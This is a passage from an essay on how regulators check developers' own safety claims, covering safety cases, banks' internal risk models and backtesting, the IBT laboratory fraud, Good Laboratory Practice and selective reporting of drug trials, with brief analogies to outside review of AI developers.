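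Leveson's example of a successful alternative to safety cases is the US nuclear submarine fleet. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs the submarines, which come in only a few classes, whereas many companies run offshore platforms, which differ widely. Detailed rules probably work better for a fleet of similar vessels than for a one-off design, because nobody has yet learned which rules a one-off design needs.

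Wilkinson's main answer to confirmation bias is a regulator that challenges the case rigorously, and he complains that Leveson gives this too little attention. But review can easily become a formality, as it did with the Nimrod, where QinetiQ was independent enough to object and did not. A useful reviewer needs the time and expertise to read the evidence, and the power to refuse approval. Requiring reviewers to record what they checked also helps, because a signature alone does not show whether they read the evidence.

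Another answer is to put the counter-arguments in the case itself. In 2020, Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. The people writing a case search for counter-arguments, called defeaters, and record each one with the reason for dismissing it, so that later readers can reopen the question. Each conclusion should follow from the claims that support it, and the writers list any remaining doubts and judge whether they are acceptable.

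The method also involves judging how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose an author starts with even odds that a system is safe. If a safe system would pass a test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is safe only to 52%. If the unsafe system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 91%. The Nimrod's long service was more like the first test, because an aircraft with a rare but deadly fault would probably also have flown for decades without this kind of fire.

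Assurance 2.0 makes one-sidedness easier to spot but cannot prevent it. An author who wants approval can list only weak objections and answer them all. It seems better for someone else to write the objections, preferably someone whose reputation depends on finding serious ones.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost "poor". All three work on safety cases at York, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. They found hardly any systematic research. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own work, and reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". A safety case also takes money and attention from other safety work, so a study should compare it with the best alternative rather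 than with doing nothing.

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the HSE statistics he points to start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show what changed when it was introduced. Counts of ordinary injuries would not help much either, since a platform with few such injuries can still explode.

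Disasters are too rare for the accident record to show whether safety cases work, and their rarity limits what tests can show too. The UK has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regime began. But if the old rules would have led to one every 20 years on average, there would still have been about a one in five chance of going 33 years without one. Technology, training and the regulator also changed over those years, which makes the effect of safety cases even harder to isolate.

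There is somewhat better evidence that writing a safety case makes companies examine their hazards. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that the offshore regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. However, the review covered perceived benefits, and people who have spent months on a safety case may think it was worthwhile for that reason.

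Habli and colleagues want researchers to study how safety cases change what engineers do, and to test rival explanations, including unfavourable ones. Researchers could also plant known errors in realistic safety cases and count how many reviewers find. This would be much quicker than waiting for disasters and could compare different kinds of reviewer, including those the developer pays, but it could not show that safety cases reduce explosions on platforms.

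## Banks' own risk models and the comparison of predictions with losses

Regulators have let banks use their own risk models in place of a standard calculation since the late 1990s. Banks gain or lose money on their trades every day, so regulators can compare a bank's predictions with its results far more often than they can compare a safety case with an accident. Economists have checked how well the models predicted losses and whether the errors tended to favour the banks.

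### What a bank gains from a low estimate

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and other borrowing, and partly with capital, which is largely its shareholders' money. If it lends €100 and has €8 of capital, it can lose €8 and still repay its depositors. Regulators set a minimum level of capital because shareholders usually prefer less. A smaller stake earns a higher return when the bank makes a profit, and governments often cover some of the losses when a bank fails.

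The minimum capital requirement comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries write into their own law. Its 1988 accord sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights. A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent, whether the company was financially sound or nearly bankrupt. This encouraged banks to choose riskier borrowers, because those loans earned more interest but required no extra capital.

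In 1996 the Committee amended the accord to cover market risk, the risk of losing money when market prices move. Banks could calculate the capital for this risk either by a standard method or with their own models, if the models met certain standards (Basel Committee, 1996). In a *Panel Discussion* about the amendment, the economist Martin Hellwig called the regulators' reliance on banks' own procedures "a remarkable innovation". The standard method remained available, so a bank that used its own model was replacing a prescribed calculation with its own.

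Basel II, published in 2004, extended the idea to loans. A bank with permission to use its own models estimates the probability that each borrower will default within the next year, and a formula set by the Committee converts this estimate into a capital requirement. Under the simpler version of the formula, the bank needs about €6.09 of capital per €100 of unsecured loan to a company with a 0.54% probability of default, and €5.19 if the probability is 0.38%. On €10 billion of such loans, the lower estimate would reduce the bank's capital requirement by €90 million.

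The Committee deliberately made requirements slightly lower on average for banks that used their own models, to compensate them for the cost of building the models, so a lower requirement is not in itself evidence of cheating. Comparing the models' predictions with what then happened is more telling.

### Counting the bad days

For trading, the prediction is value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed only a small share of the time. If a bank's one-day 99% value at risk is €10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. Under the 1996 rules, the capital requirement was usually the bank's average ten-day value at risk multiplied by at least three. According to the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), banks objected to the multiplier, but the Committee kept it.

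Supervisors check the model by backtesting, which means comparing earlier predictions with what later happened. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes the procedure. Every quarter, the bank looks back over about 250 trading days and counts the exceptions, which are the days when it lost more than its one-day estimate. (Over ten days, traders change their positions too much for the comparison to mean anything.)

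An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but luck matters. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. This gives 8.1% for no exceptions, 20.5% for one, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. These add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more.

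The Committee sorts the results into three zones, each with its own multiplier. The last three columns give the chance that a model falls in each zone if its estimates actually cover 99%, 98% or 97% of days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model (99%) | Poor model (98%) | Worse model (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green: 0–4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow: 5–9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
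| Red: 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A bank with an accurate model therefore has about a one in nine chance of leaving the green zone in any year, and about a two in three chance of doing so at least once in ten years. A model that covers only 98% of days produces twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it has a 44% chance of staying green in any year. Its chance of staying green for three consecutive years is only about 8%. The Committee acknowledges that no single cut-off would catch most poor models without also penalising many good ones, and created the yellow zone for that reason.

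In the yellow zone, the multiplier normally rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank has to explain each exception. A calculation error, such as dividing by the wrong number, is a serious fault, while an unusually volatile day in the markets may be bad luck. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic. These rules put the burden of proof on the bank that built the model, which seems right because the bank has the records needed to find the cause of an exception.

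The count also depends on what a bank includes in its daily results. Steady fee income could hide a trading loss, and trades made during the day could cause a loss that the model was not designed to predict. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* now requires banks to count once using actual results and once using what the previous evening's positions would have earned if the bank had made no trades, and to apply the higher count.

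### A penalty that barely covers the saving

Suppose an accurate model would give a bank a ten-day value at risk of €100 million, and the capital requirement is three times that, or €300 million. If daily results follow a normal distribution, an estimate about 12% lower covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If the bank reports this lower figure, €88 million, its requirement immediately falls to €264 million. If it then has five exceptions, the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.4 and the requirement rises to €299 million, about the same as if it had reported accurately.

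The Committee chose the increases to bring a poor model back to the 99% standard. That makes sense for a bank that has made an honest mistake. But a penalty that only recovers the missing capital, and only when the test catches the bank, gives a dishonest bank little reason to change.

Based on the odds in the table, after a year of results the bank that reports €88 million would have an average multiplier of about 3.32 and hold about €292 million in capital. The honest bank would have an average multiplier of 3.05, because it is sometimes unlucky, and would hold €305 million. Understating risk therefore still slightly reduces the capital a bank must hold, and the bank also holds less during the months before anyone notices. A supervisor can also ban the bank from using its model, which may well be the more effective threat.

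### Losses too rare to count

Backtesting is useful because trading produces 250 results a year, but it works much worse for large, rare losses. Suppose a trader sells protection against market crashes, earns a little on most days and loses €500 million on one day in 1,000. A 99% value-at-risk estimate can exclude that loss entirely. In 78% of years the loss never occurs, and when it does, it counts as a single exception, the same as a loss one euro above the estimate. The Committee tells supervisors to consider the size of losses, but its guideline for the multiplier is based on the number of exceptions.

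Exceptions, the days when losses exceed a model's prediction, also tend to cluster. Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, collected figures from the reports of 19 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2016. Accurate 99% models should have produced about 0.63 exceptions per bank each quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.05 from 2007 to 2010 and 0.19 afterwards. The models therefore underestimated losses during the financial crisis, when capital mattered most, but the average for the whole period doesn't show this because, at 0.4, it is below the expected rate.

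Some risks were missing from the models altogether. After the crisis, the Basel Committee acknowledged in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* that the 1996 rules did not capture some key risks of trading. It added a capital charge for the risk that the issuer of a bond or similar product defaults or has its credit rating cut.

Loans are even harder to backtest. A bank with 500 loans and an estimated default probability of 0.1% a year expects one default every two years. If the true probability is 0.5%, it should expect 2.5 defaults a year, but it has a 29% chance of seeing at most one in a given year. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so ten good years may provide little more information than one observation. The Basel II formula is meant to give a bank enough capital to survive all but one year in 1,000. By the rule of three, confirming that directly would take about 3,000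 years without a failure. Researchers can instead pool default estimates from many banks and compare them with actual defaults.

### German loans under two sets of rules

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' predictions with losses, using records from Germany's central bank on loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 large ones had opted to use their own models. As supervisors approved each model, these banks moved loans in batches to new rules that based capital requirements on the bank's own estimates. Between 2008 and 2012, a bank could therefore have some loans under the new rules and others outside them, although it estimated a default probability for both.

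When two banks lend to the same company, their estimates of the chance that it will default in a given year should be similar, even if only one bank has moved its loan to its own model for capital purposes. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected the capital requirement. If the estimates for a typical loan were too low by this much, the requirement should have been 12.5% to 17.5% higher.

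Actual defaults support the same conclusion. For loans under the banks' own models, the average predicted default rate was 1.8% and the actual rate was 2.6%. For the other loans at the same banks, the predicted rate was 2.6% and the actual rate was 2.2%. The banks' own models underestimated defaults in all five years. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have added €34.7 billion to the capital required for the unsecured part of the loans, an increase of 76%.

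That figure may overstate the long-run shortfall because the period began with a deep recession. But the recession cannot explain why the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans.

The underestimates were also largest where they saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest predicted risk, companies defaulted nearly nine times as often as the banks had estimated, compared with 1.2 times as often in the riskiest quarter. Random error would produce some of this pattern even if every bank were honest, because sorting loans by a noisy estimate puts many of the accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But the sorting should also put overestimates in the highest group, and the estimates there were still too low. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates than other banks for the same company in the same year, which is harder to attribute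 to random error.

### Innocent explanations for the German results

The bias does not seem to have arisen simply because banks moved their most optimistic models to the new rules first. Supervisors had to approve each model, and banks had to show that they had already used it internally for three years. The approved models were slightly better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not, although a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate all of their risks. The bias was also worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. If banks had simply chosen optimistic models, the bias should have been much the same for both groups of loans.

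The winner's curse is a more persuasive explanation, although the interest rates count against it. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a company's risk, and the one with the lowest estimate wins its business by offering the cheapest loan. The records then contain only that bank's estimate. This would explain why new loans were worse, and Behn and colleagues cannot rule it out. But a bank that won business because it thought a company was safe should have charged less, and banks charged more on the loans with optimistic estimates. Interest on those loans averaged about 8.8%, against 7.9% for the others, and the difference remained for loans to the same company in the same year.

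The interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew about the risk, but they are not conclusive. Behn and colleagues had to calculate them from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 of nearly 300,000 yearly loan records. Interest rates can also reflect factors besides default risk, such as how easily a borrower could borrow elsewhere.

Banks that had permission to estimate more of the inputs themselves had lower capital requirements and higher loan losses, on average, than other banks. This is some evidence against another possible explanation, that the rules were too rigid because banks could not freely adjust an approved model when they learned something new. If rigidity were the problem, the banks with more freedom should have done better. However, this was only a comparison of averages, because there were too few data for a firm statistical test.

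Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and the pattern could have arisen without it. Models of company defaults rely mainly on accounts but can also include judgments, such as how good a company's managers are. A loan officer who leaves out a doubt about the managers lowers the estimated risk of default without entering a false number. The banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new rules. Supervisors would probably have noticed such a cut.

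Supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, and many banks had more than 100 each. A single model often covered too few defaults to reveal a bias that was clear in the pooled data. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates. They could reject a model, but they lacked some of the evidence they needed to decide when to do so.

### The same question in 21 countries

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. They measured the ratio of each bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, to its total assets before and after it received permission to use its own models. The ratio fell by 0.029 from an average of 0.515. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% with no additional capital.

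A fall of that size could have an innocent cause, such as banks moving into safer loans. When Mariathasan and Merrouche accounted for the types of loan, the effect was no longer statistically significant, but only 148 observations had the necessary detail. The effect reappeared when they stopped adjusting for the year, but this is weak evidence because the period included a financial crisis. The effect also persisted among banks with little capital.

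Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue or merger, the ratio rose beforehand only at those that had not yet switched to their own models. It fell at weakly capitalised banks that had switched. If the old weights had been too high and better models had correctly lowered them, the new figures should still have risen at banks heading for trouble.

Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that if the fall in reported risk weights came from accidental errors in the models, it should not depend on how closely banks are monitored. Yet the fall was smaller in countries with stronger external auditing and larger where supervisors had many banks using their own models to oversee. If the models had misjudged borrowers, weakly capitalised banks that switched to them should also have gone on to report more bad loans. They did not, although a weak bank may be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad.

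This is weaker evidence of deliberate understatement than the German study, because countries with strict auditors differ in many other ways and nobody could compare two estimates for the same borrower. But it suggests that the problem extended beyond Germany.

### Whether penalties improve the models

Sizova asked whether penalties led banks to improve their trading models. The 19 banks she studied reported 98 changes to their models. She classified 53 of the changes as lowering the capital requirement, 30 as raising it and the rest as having no clear effect. One more exception in the previous year raised the chance that a bank would adopt a stricter model in a given quarter by only about 3 percentage points. Seven of the banks incurred no penalties during the period.

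Banks that reported a new model went on to have 2.8 times as many exceptions in that quarter as banks that did not. The difference remained after Sizova adjusted for market volatility and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter, which could both prompt banks to revise their models and cause exceptions. Turbulence in one bank's particular markets could still explain some of the difference, and with only 19 banks, a few bad quarters at one of them can affect the result a lot.

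She also argues that Basel III, the post-crisis reforms, weakened the incentives by halving the penalties. The increase in the multiplier for ten exceptions did fall from 1.00 to 0.50. But the Committee's current guidance also halves the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so ten exceptions still raise the requirement by a third, and the penalties look about as weak as before.

The economist Jean-Edouard Colliard developed a theory of this problem in *Strategic selection of risk models and bank capital regulation* (2019), one of the works that Sizova builds on. A bank can often choose between several defensible models. If they give capital requirements of €4 billion, €5 billion and €6 billion, the bank can always pick the lowest without lying. The supervisor can audit the models, but audits are expensive. It can also make the requirement less sensitive to the model. If only half of any difference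 between models counted, choosing the lowest model over the middle one would reduce the requirement by €0.5 billion instead of €1 billion, and the supervisor could audit less. The drawback is that capital requirements would then reflect real differences in risk less closely.

### New tests for trading models

Basel III restricts which trading risks a bank may model. Regulators now approve models for individual trading desks, and the Basel Committee requires banks to test each desk every quarter. Some risk factors, such as those whose values in the model a bank has set by judgment, generally do not qualify for the main model and carry a separate capital charge. The main capital calculation now uses expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, so the size of rare losses matters as well as their number.

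The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sends a trading desk back to the standard method if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The first limit is lenient. A model that covers losses on only 95% of days would produce, on average, five times as many exceptions as it should, yet stay within that limit about half the time. However, a day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid one by omitting the result.

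A second test doesn't depend on large losses occurring. The bank uses each day's real price movements to calculate the profit or loss that its risk model would give for the desk's positions, and compares this with the figure from the more detailed systems it uses for its accounts. Over 250 days, the two sets of figures must rise and fall together closely enough and have a similar spread. If the correlation between their rankings is below 0.7, the desk loses the right to use the model.

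Suppose a desk holds company bonds and its model tracks general interest rates but ignores the extra interest that risky companies pay. The profit or loss calculated from the model will differ from the desk's own figure on ordinary days, long before a crisis causes a large loss. Comparing the two figures therefore seems more useful than waiting for exceptions. But the comparison can't show whether the model assigns the right probability to a crash, because it uses only price movements that have already happened.

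### The output floor

For loans, Basel III sets minimum values for the default probabilities banks may use and gives banks less freedom in estimating them. Supervisors have also checked existing models more closely. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review that included more than 200 on-site examinations.

The output floor is a cruder safeguard. Under the Committee's 2017 agreement, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the standard calculation would give. Suppose the standard calculation gives €80 billion and the bank's own models give €40 billion. The floor is 72.5% of €80 billion, or €58 billion, so the bank must use that figure. At 8%, its capital requirement rises from €3.2 billion to €4.64 billion. Changing the models to give €35 billion would not lower that requirement.

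The floor does much less to correct smaller understatements. If the models gave €65 billion when the true figure was €75 billion, the floor would have no effect. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49.0% under the banks' own models and 61.6% for loans still under the standard rules. The first figure is about 80% of the second, though the comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans. A bank with that ratio across its whole business would be above the floor, even though its estimates might be as biased as those Behn and colleagues found.

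Banks argue that the floor makes those with safe loans hold too much capital. The standard calculation can use a company's external credit rating, but only 0.1% of the companies in the German data had one, so nearly all the rest received the same 100% weight. A bank whose models correctly identified safe borrowers would have to hold capital as if those borrowers were riskier, and might respond by lending to riskier companies. That was the main complaint about the 1988 accord. A bank whose models already put it well below the floor also has less reason to spend money improving them.

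This is a serious drawback, and it affects honest and dishonest banks alike. But the banks' argument depends on supervisors being able to recognise an accurate model, and the German evidence suggests that they often couldn't. Until supervisors can check the models better, it seems reasonable to allow them only with a floor, though that evidence doesn't support 72.5% in particular. The Committee has also given way on a floor before. The 1996 rules included a smaller one, which kept part of the market-risk charge from falling below half of the standard figure. The Basel Committee's *Modification of the Basle Capital Accord of July 1988* (1997) removed it after discussions with banks, before the deadline for the rules to take effect.

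Countries have adopted the new floor at different speeds. The EU's floor started at 50% in January 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and is scheduled to reach 72.5% in 2030. The UK chose to start in January 2027. Canada moved faster at first, but in 2025 it froze its floor at 67.5% until further notice. US regulators proposed their version of the reforms in 2023, then began redrafting it after strong opposition from banks.

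## Laboratory records, inspections and the problem of selective reporting

Nobody finds out how much harm most pesticides or soaps cause, whereas banks eventually find out which of their loans go bad. If a chemical caused a few extra cancers 20 years later, doctors would probably never trace them to it. Regulators therefore rely on animal studies, which companies run themselves or pay a contractor to run. Until the late 1970s, US agencies largely trusted the reports of these studies. After the country's largest private testing laboratory turned out to have made up results, the agencies began to demand records that an inspector could check.

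### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for the companies that sold them. The historians Rosner and Markowitz (2023) write in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* that IBT produced about 22,000 studies and did 35% to 40% of all tests in private US laboratories.

Staff called one of the laboratory's animal rooms the Swamp. The journalist Keith Schneider reports in *Faking It*, which draws on grand jury testimony, that a faulty watering system sprayed the cages and flooded the floor, and that 80% of the animals in one two-year study died. Many rats rotted before anyone examined them, and technicians recorded these as "TBD/TDA", for "too badly decomposed/technician destroyed animal". Such a study can't show whether a chemical is harmful, because nobody knows what killed the rats.

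In 1981 a grand jury indicted IBT's former president and three colleagues over studies of four products, in *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois). Prosecutors alleged that IBT invented the results of blood and urine tests it had never performed for Naprosyn, an arthritis drug. They also alleged that it reported feeding two pesticides to mice for 18 months, when the studies had lasted only 14. Both pesticide reports allegedly described a control group fed benzidine, a known carcinogen, though no such group existed. For TCC, an antibacterial used in deodorant soap, the managers allegedly hid two pathologists' conclusions that even the lowest dose damaged rats' testes.

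On October 21, 1983, a Chicago court found three of the four defendants guilty of mail fraud and making false statements to the government (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 1983). The judge had already granted a mistrial to the fourth, IBT's founder Joseph Calandra, who needed heart surgery.

IBT was an outside laboratory, but it was hardly independent of its customers. Rosner and Markowitz, who have been expert witnesses against the chemical company Monsanto, describe how one toxicologist left Monsanto for IBT, ran rat studies there on Monsanto's products, and then returned to Monsanto. He was one of the three men convicted. Even an outside contractor has a reason to please the developer, because it wants more work.

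### A study with no cancers

The fraud came to light because one set of results was implausibly good. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, was spot-checking reports that companies had submitted when he pulled out IBT's Naprosyn study. He told Schneider that none of the rats had developed cancer, although some always do in long studies. He visited IBT that April and found that rats listed as dead in one part of the records were alive in another.

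The problems were not hard to see once people looked at the records. The drug company Sandoz examined a study that IBT had done for it and wrote to the FDA that some animals appeared to have died more than once. A Senate subcommittee discussed the letter at a hearing in March 1977 (US Senate, *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977*, 1977).

The FDA could not tell how far the problem went. It asked IBT for a list of all its studies, but IBT's lawyers supplied names only client by client. After seven letters covering about 15 companies, the agency still did not know what fraction of the list it had, and it had no legal power to demand the rest. Outside reviewers of AI developers can face a similar difficulty, since they can ask only for records they know exist. Federal agents told Schneider that IBT had shredded the raw data for at least one herbicide by the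 time the Justice Department seized 30,000 documents.

Naprosyn also stayed on sale. The FDA had approved it in March 1976, a month before Gross's visit, and IBT's study was the only long-term cancer study of the drug. Officials told the Senate hearing that they would not have approved it if they had known. But the law required a hearing before they could withdraw it, and the agency now had the burden of proof. "More uncertainty about safety is not one of the reasons for withdrawal," said Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs. A company that got a product approved with bad evidence could therefore keep selling it for years while the FDA tried to prove its case.

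Government auditors later found that companies had used more than 10,000 IBT studies to register products in the US, and considered nearly 2,000 of them primary research. The EPA reviewed 801 tests of pesticides and rejected most of them. In July 1983 it gave the makers of 34 pesticides 90 days to show that their products were safe, or to promise to do so (The Christian Science Monitor, *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers*, 1983).

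A product can be safe even if a study of it was invalid, but nobody could have told from IBT's reports which products were safe. The maker of the two pesticides in the indictment repeated the mouse studies, and the EPA accepted the results in 1982. Monsanto says in *Testing fraud* (2005) that it repeated all the invalid studies of its Roundup weedkiller. IBT had declared the insecticide toxaphene harmless, but a National Cancer Institute study linked it to liver cancer in rodents in 1979, and the EPA cancelled most of its uses three years later.

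### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA proposed new rules, called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), in November 1976 and completed them two years later. RQA's training page *USA Population Safety at Risk* says that they took effect in June 1979 and that an FDA survey had found similar problems at other laboratories. The EPA issued its own GLP rules in 1983. The FDA's rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022).

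A laboratory must write a protocol before the study begins, setting out the purpose, the doses, the number of animals and the measurements staff will make. Staff can change the plan, but they must record the change and the reason for it, and the scientist in charge must sign and date that record. A laboratory can still stop a study after 14 months because its mice are dying, but its records will show that the study was stopped then.

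The study director, the scientist in charge, is responsible for the whole study. Responsibility was easier to avoid at IBT. A technician named Philip Smith refused to sign the Naprosyn report because the final blood and urine tests had not been done. His copy of the finished report contained results for those tests, and someone had written his name on the signature page.

Each laboratory also needs a quality assurance unit, whose members cannot work on the studies they check. They inspect each study while it is under way and compare the final report with the raw data. They also keep a master schedule of every study at the laboratory, indexed by the substance tested, the kind of list the FDA could not get from IBT.

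The unit's members still work for the laboratory, which limits their independence. FDA inspectors do not normally see the unit's criticisms, because its members might write less candidly if they expected a regulator to read them. That seems a sensible trade, provided inspectors can see everything else.

Staff must record observations promptly and correct mistakes without hiding the original entry. The laboratory keeps these records and the tissue samples so that someone else can reconstruct the study. It can discard most records five years after the company submits the results, and sometimes sooner, even though the product may stay on sale for decades.

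Finally, the laboratory must let FDA inspectors in. If it refuses, the agency can ignore the study, and it can disqualify a laboratory for serious violations. The rules work only if regulators use these powers, and POGO, a US watchdog group, complained that the FDA's medical-device centre had apparently decided not to enforce the rules.

### Accepting another country's data

GLP also made it easier for countries to rely on each other's studies. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country follows an OECD test method and GLP, regulators in the others must accept the data for their own assessments. A company that has fed a chemical to rats in Germany does not have to repeat the study in Japan, which saves money and animals.

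Japan can still reach a different conclusion about the chemical, because the countries agreed to accept data and not each other's decisions. The company pays for the test and may run it, but the OECD sets the method.

The arrangement depends on inspectors in other countries doing their job. *Over 35 years of good laboratory practice (GLP) in Germany* (2026), from the German risk-assessment institute BfR, reports that more than 40 countries have adopted the OECD's GLP principles and that Germany has carried out almost 2,000 inspections since 1990. The German programme now covers 146 test facilities. If that number had been constant, inspectors would have visited each facility about once every two and a half years, so a two-year study could begin and end between visits.

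In October 2019, German television journalists alleged that LPT, a large GLP-certified animal-testing laboratory in Hamburg, had manipulated studies. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Dangerous Confidence in "Good Laboratory Practice"* (2020), cited reports that this had gone on since 2005. Some LPT studies were part of an earlier European assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. In March 2020, the regulators reassessing glyphosate called the alleged fraud "only a suspicion" but said they would reject the studies if it was proved, according to *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020), published by the Dutch pesticide authority, Ctgb. Fraud at one approved laboratory can affect decisions in dozens of countries.

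### What inspectors catch and what they miss

Inspectors are good at finding mismatches between a report and the laboratory's records. They can compare a table in the report with the notebooks, look for the tissue slides behind a diagnosis and check that the laboratory had as many rats as it reported. These checks would have exposed most of IBT's fabrications, because IBT made up missing data afterwards and left the real records in its files.

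More careful fraud is harder to catch. If a technician records a plausible weight every Monday without weighing the rat, the notebook will still match the report. In 1991, long after both agencies had adopted GLP, the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories in Texas for allegedly falsifying pesticide data. A court later sent the owner to prison.

GLP inspections also do little to improve a weak design. A laboratory that tests a chemical on 20 rats will probably miss a tumour that the chemical causes in one rat in 100, even if an inspector confirms that the laboratory followed its protocol.

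A company can also leave a study out of its application. According to Rosner and Markowitz, IBT's early tests of Monsanto's PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, were not "as favorable as we had hoped". Monsanto then sent "cleaned up" samples and arranged to repeat some of the studies "to arrive at better conclusions". Retesting would have been reasonable if Monsanto had cleaned up the product it sold in the same way. But a company that repeats a test until it gets the result it wants can mislead a regulator even if its laboratory records are accurate.

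### The best of ten tests

The arithmetic is the same as for the 59 runs of a reactor model. If an unsafe product passes a test with probability q, the chance that it passes at least one of k independent tests is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A test that catches 90% of unsafe products therefore catches only about 35% of them if the company can run it ten times and submit the best result. (AI developers can do something similar by testing several versions of a model on a benchmark and publishing only the highest score.)

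The passing result also becomes much weaker evidence. If safe products pass a test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time, a pass on a single test raises the probability that a product is safe from 50% to 90%. If the pass is the best result from ten independent tests, the probability rises only to about 61%, because nearly every safe product and most unsafe ones would pass at least once.

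Yet if the regulator saw all ten tests, the one pass and nine failures would leave almost no doubt that the product was unsafe. The regulator therefore needs to know how many tests the company ran as well as the result of the one it submitted.

Real tests are rarely fully independent. If a product has a flaw that every test would reveal, repeating the test won't help the company. But a company that can also choose which measurement to report, or when to stop, gets several chances to pass in a single study.

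### Antidepressants in the files and in the journals

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked as an FDA reviewer, measured selective reporting by comparing the agency's files with medical journals. Companies must give the FDA full reports of their studies of a new drug, and they file the protocols of US trials in advance, so the agency knows about trials that are never published in a journal. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

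The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 that the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought 94% were positive, but by the FDA's judgment, 51% of all the trials were. On average, the drugs' benefit looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

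All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined the FDA's results, so leaving trials unpublished had not made a useless drug look effective. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. But the comparison shows that a regulator with all the trials can judge a drug very differently from readers who have only the published ones.

### Announcing the test in advance

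Trial registration gives outsiders some of the same protection. Researchers publicly record a trial and its main outcome before the results exist. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required the results of most of them to be posted within a year of completion. Anyone can then notice if a trial's results were never reported, or if researchers replaced its main outcome with a more favorable one.

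*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US government-funded heart-disease trials. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their main outcome publicly, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Better routine care may explain some of the drop, since it leaves less room for a new treatment to help, but a drop this large suggests that researchers had often chosen their outcome after seeing the data.

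Registering a trial does not guarantee that its results will be reported. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results under US law. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all.

The FDA has a stronger safeguard because it also receives data on individual patients, in a standard electronic format for trials that began after December 2016. Its statisticians can rerun the company's analysis, include patients the company excluded and check whether the result depends on one hospital. This catches errors and choices favorable to the company that a summary would hide, but it can't show that the patients' records were true. Inspectors have to visit hospitals to check that.

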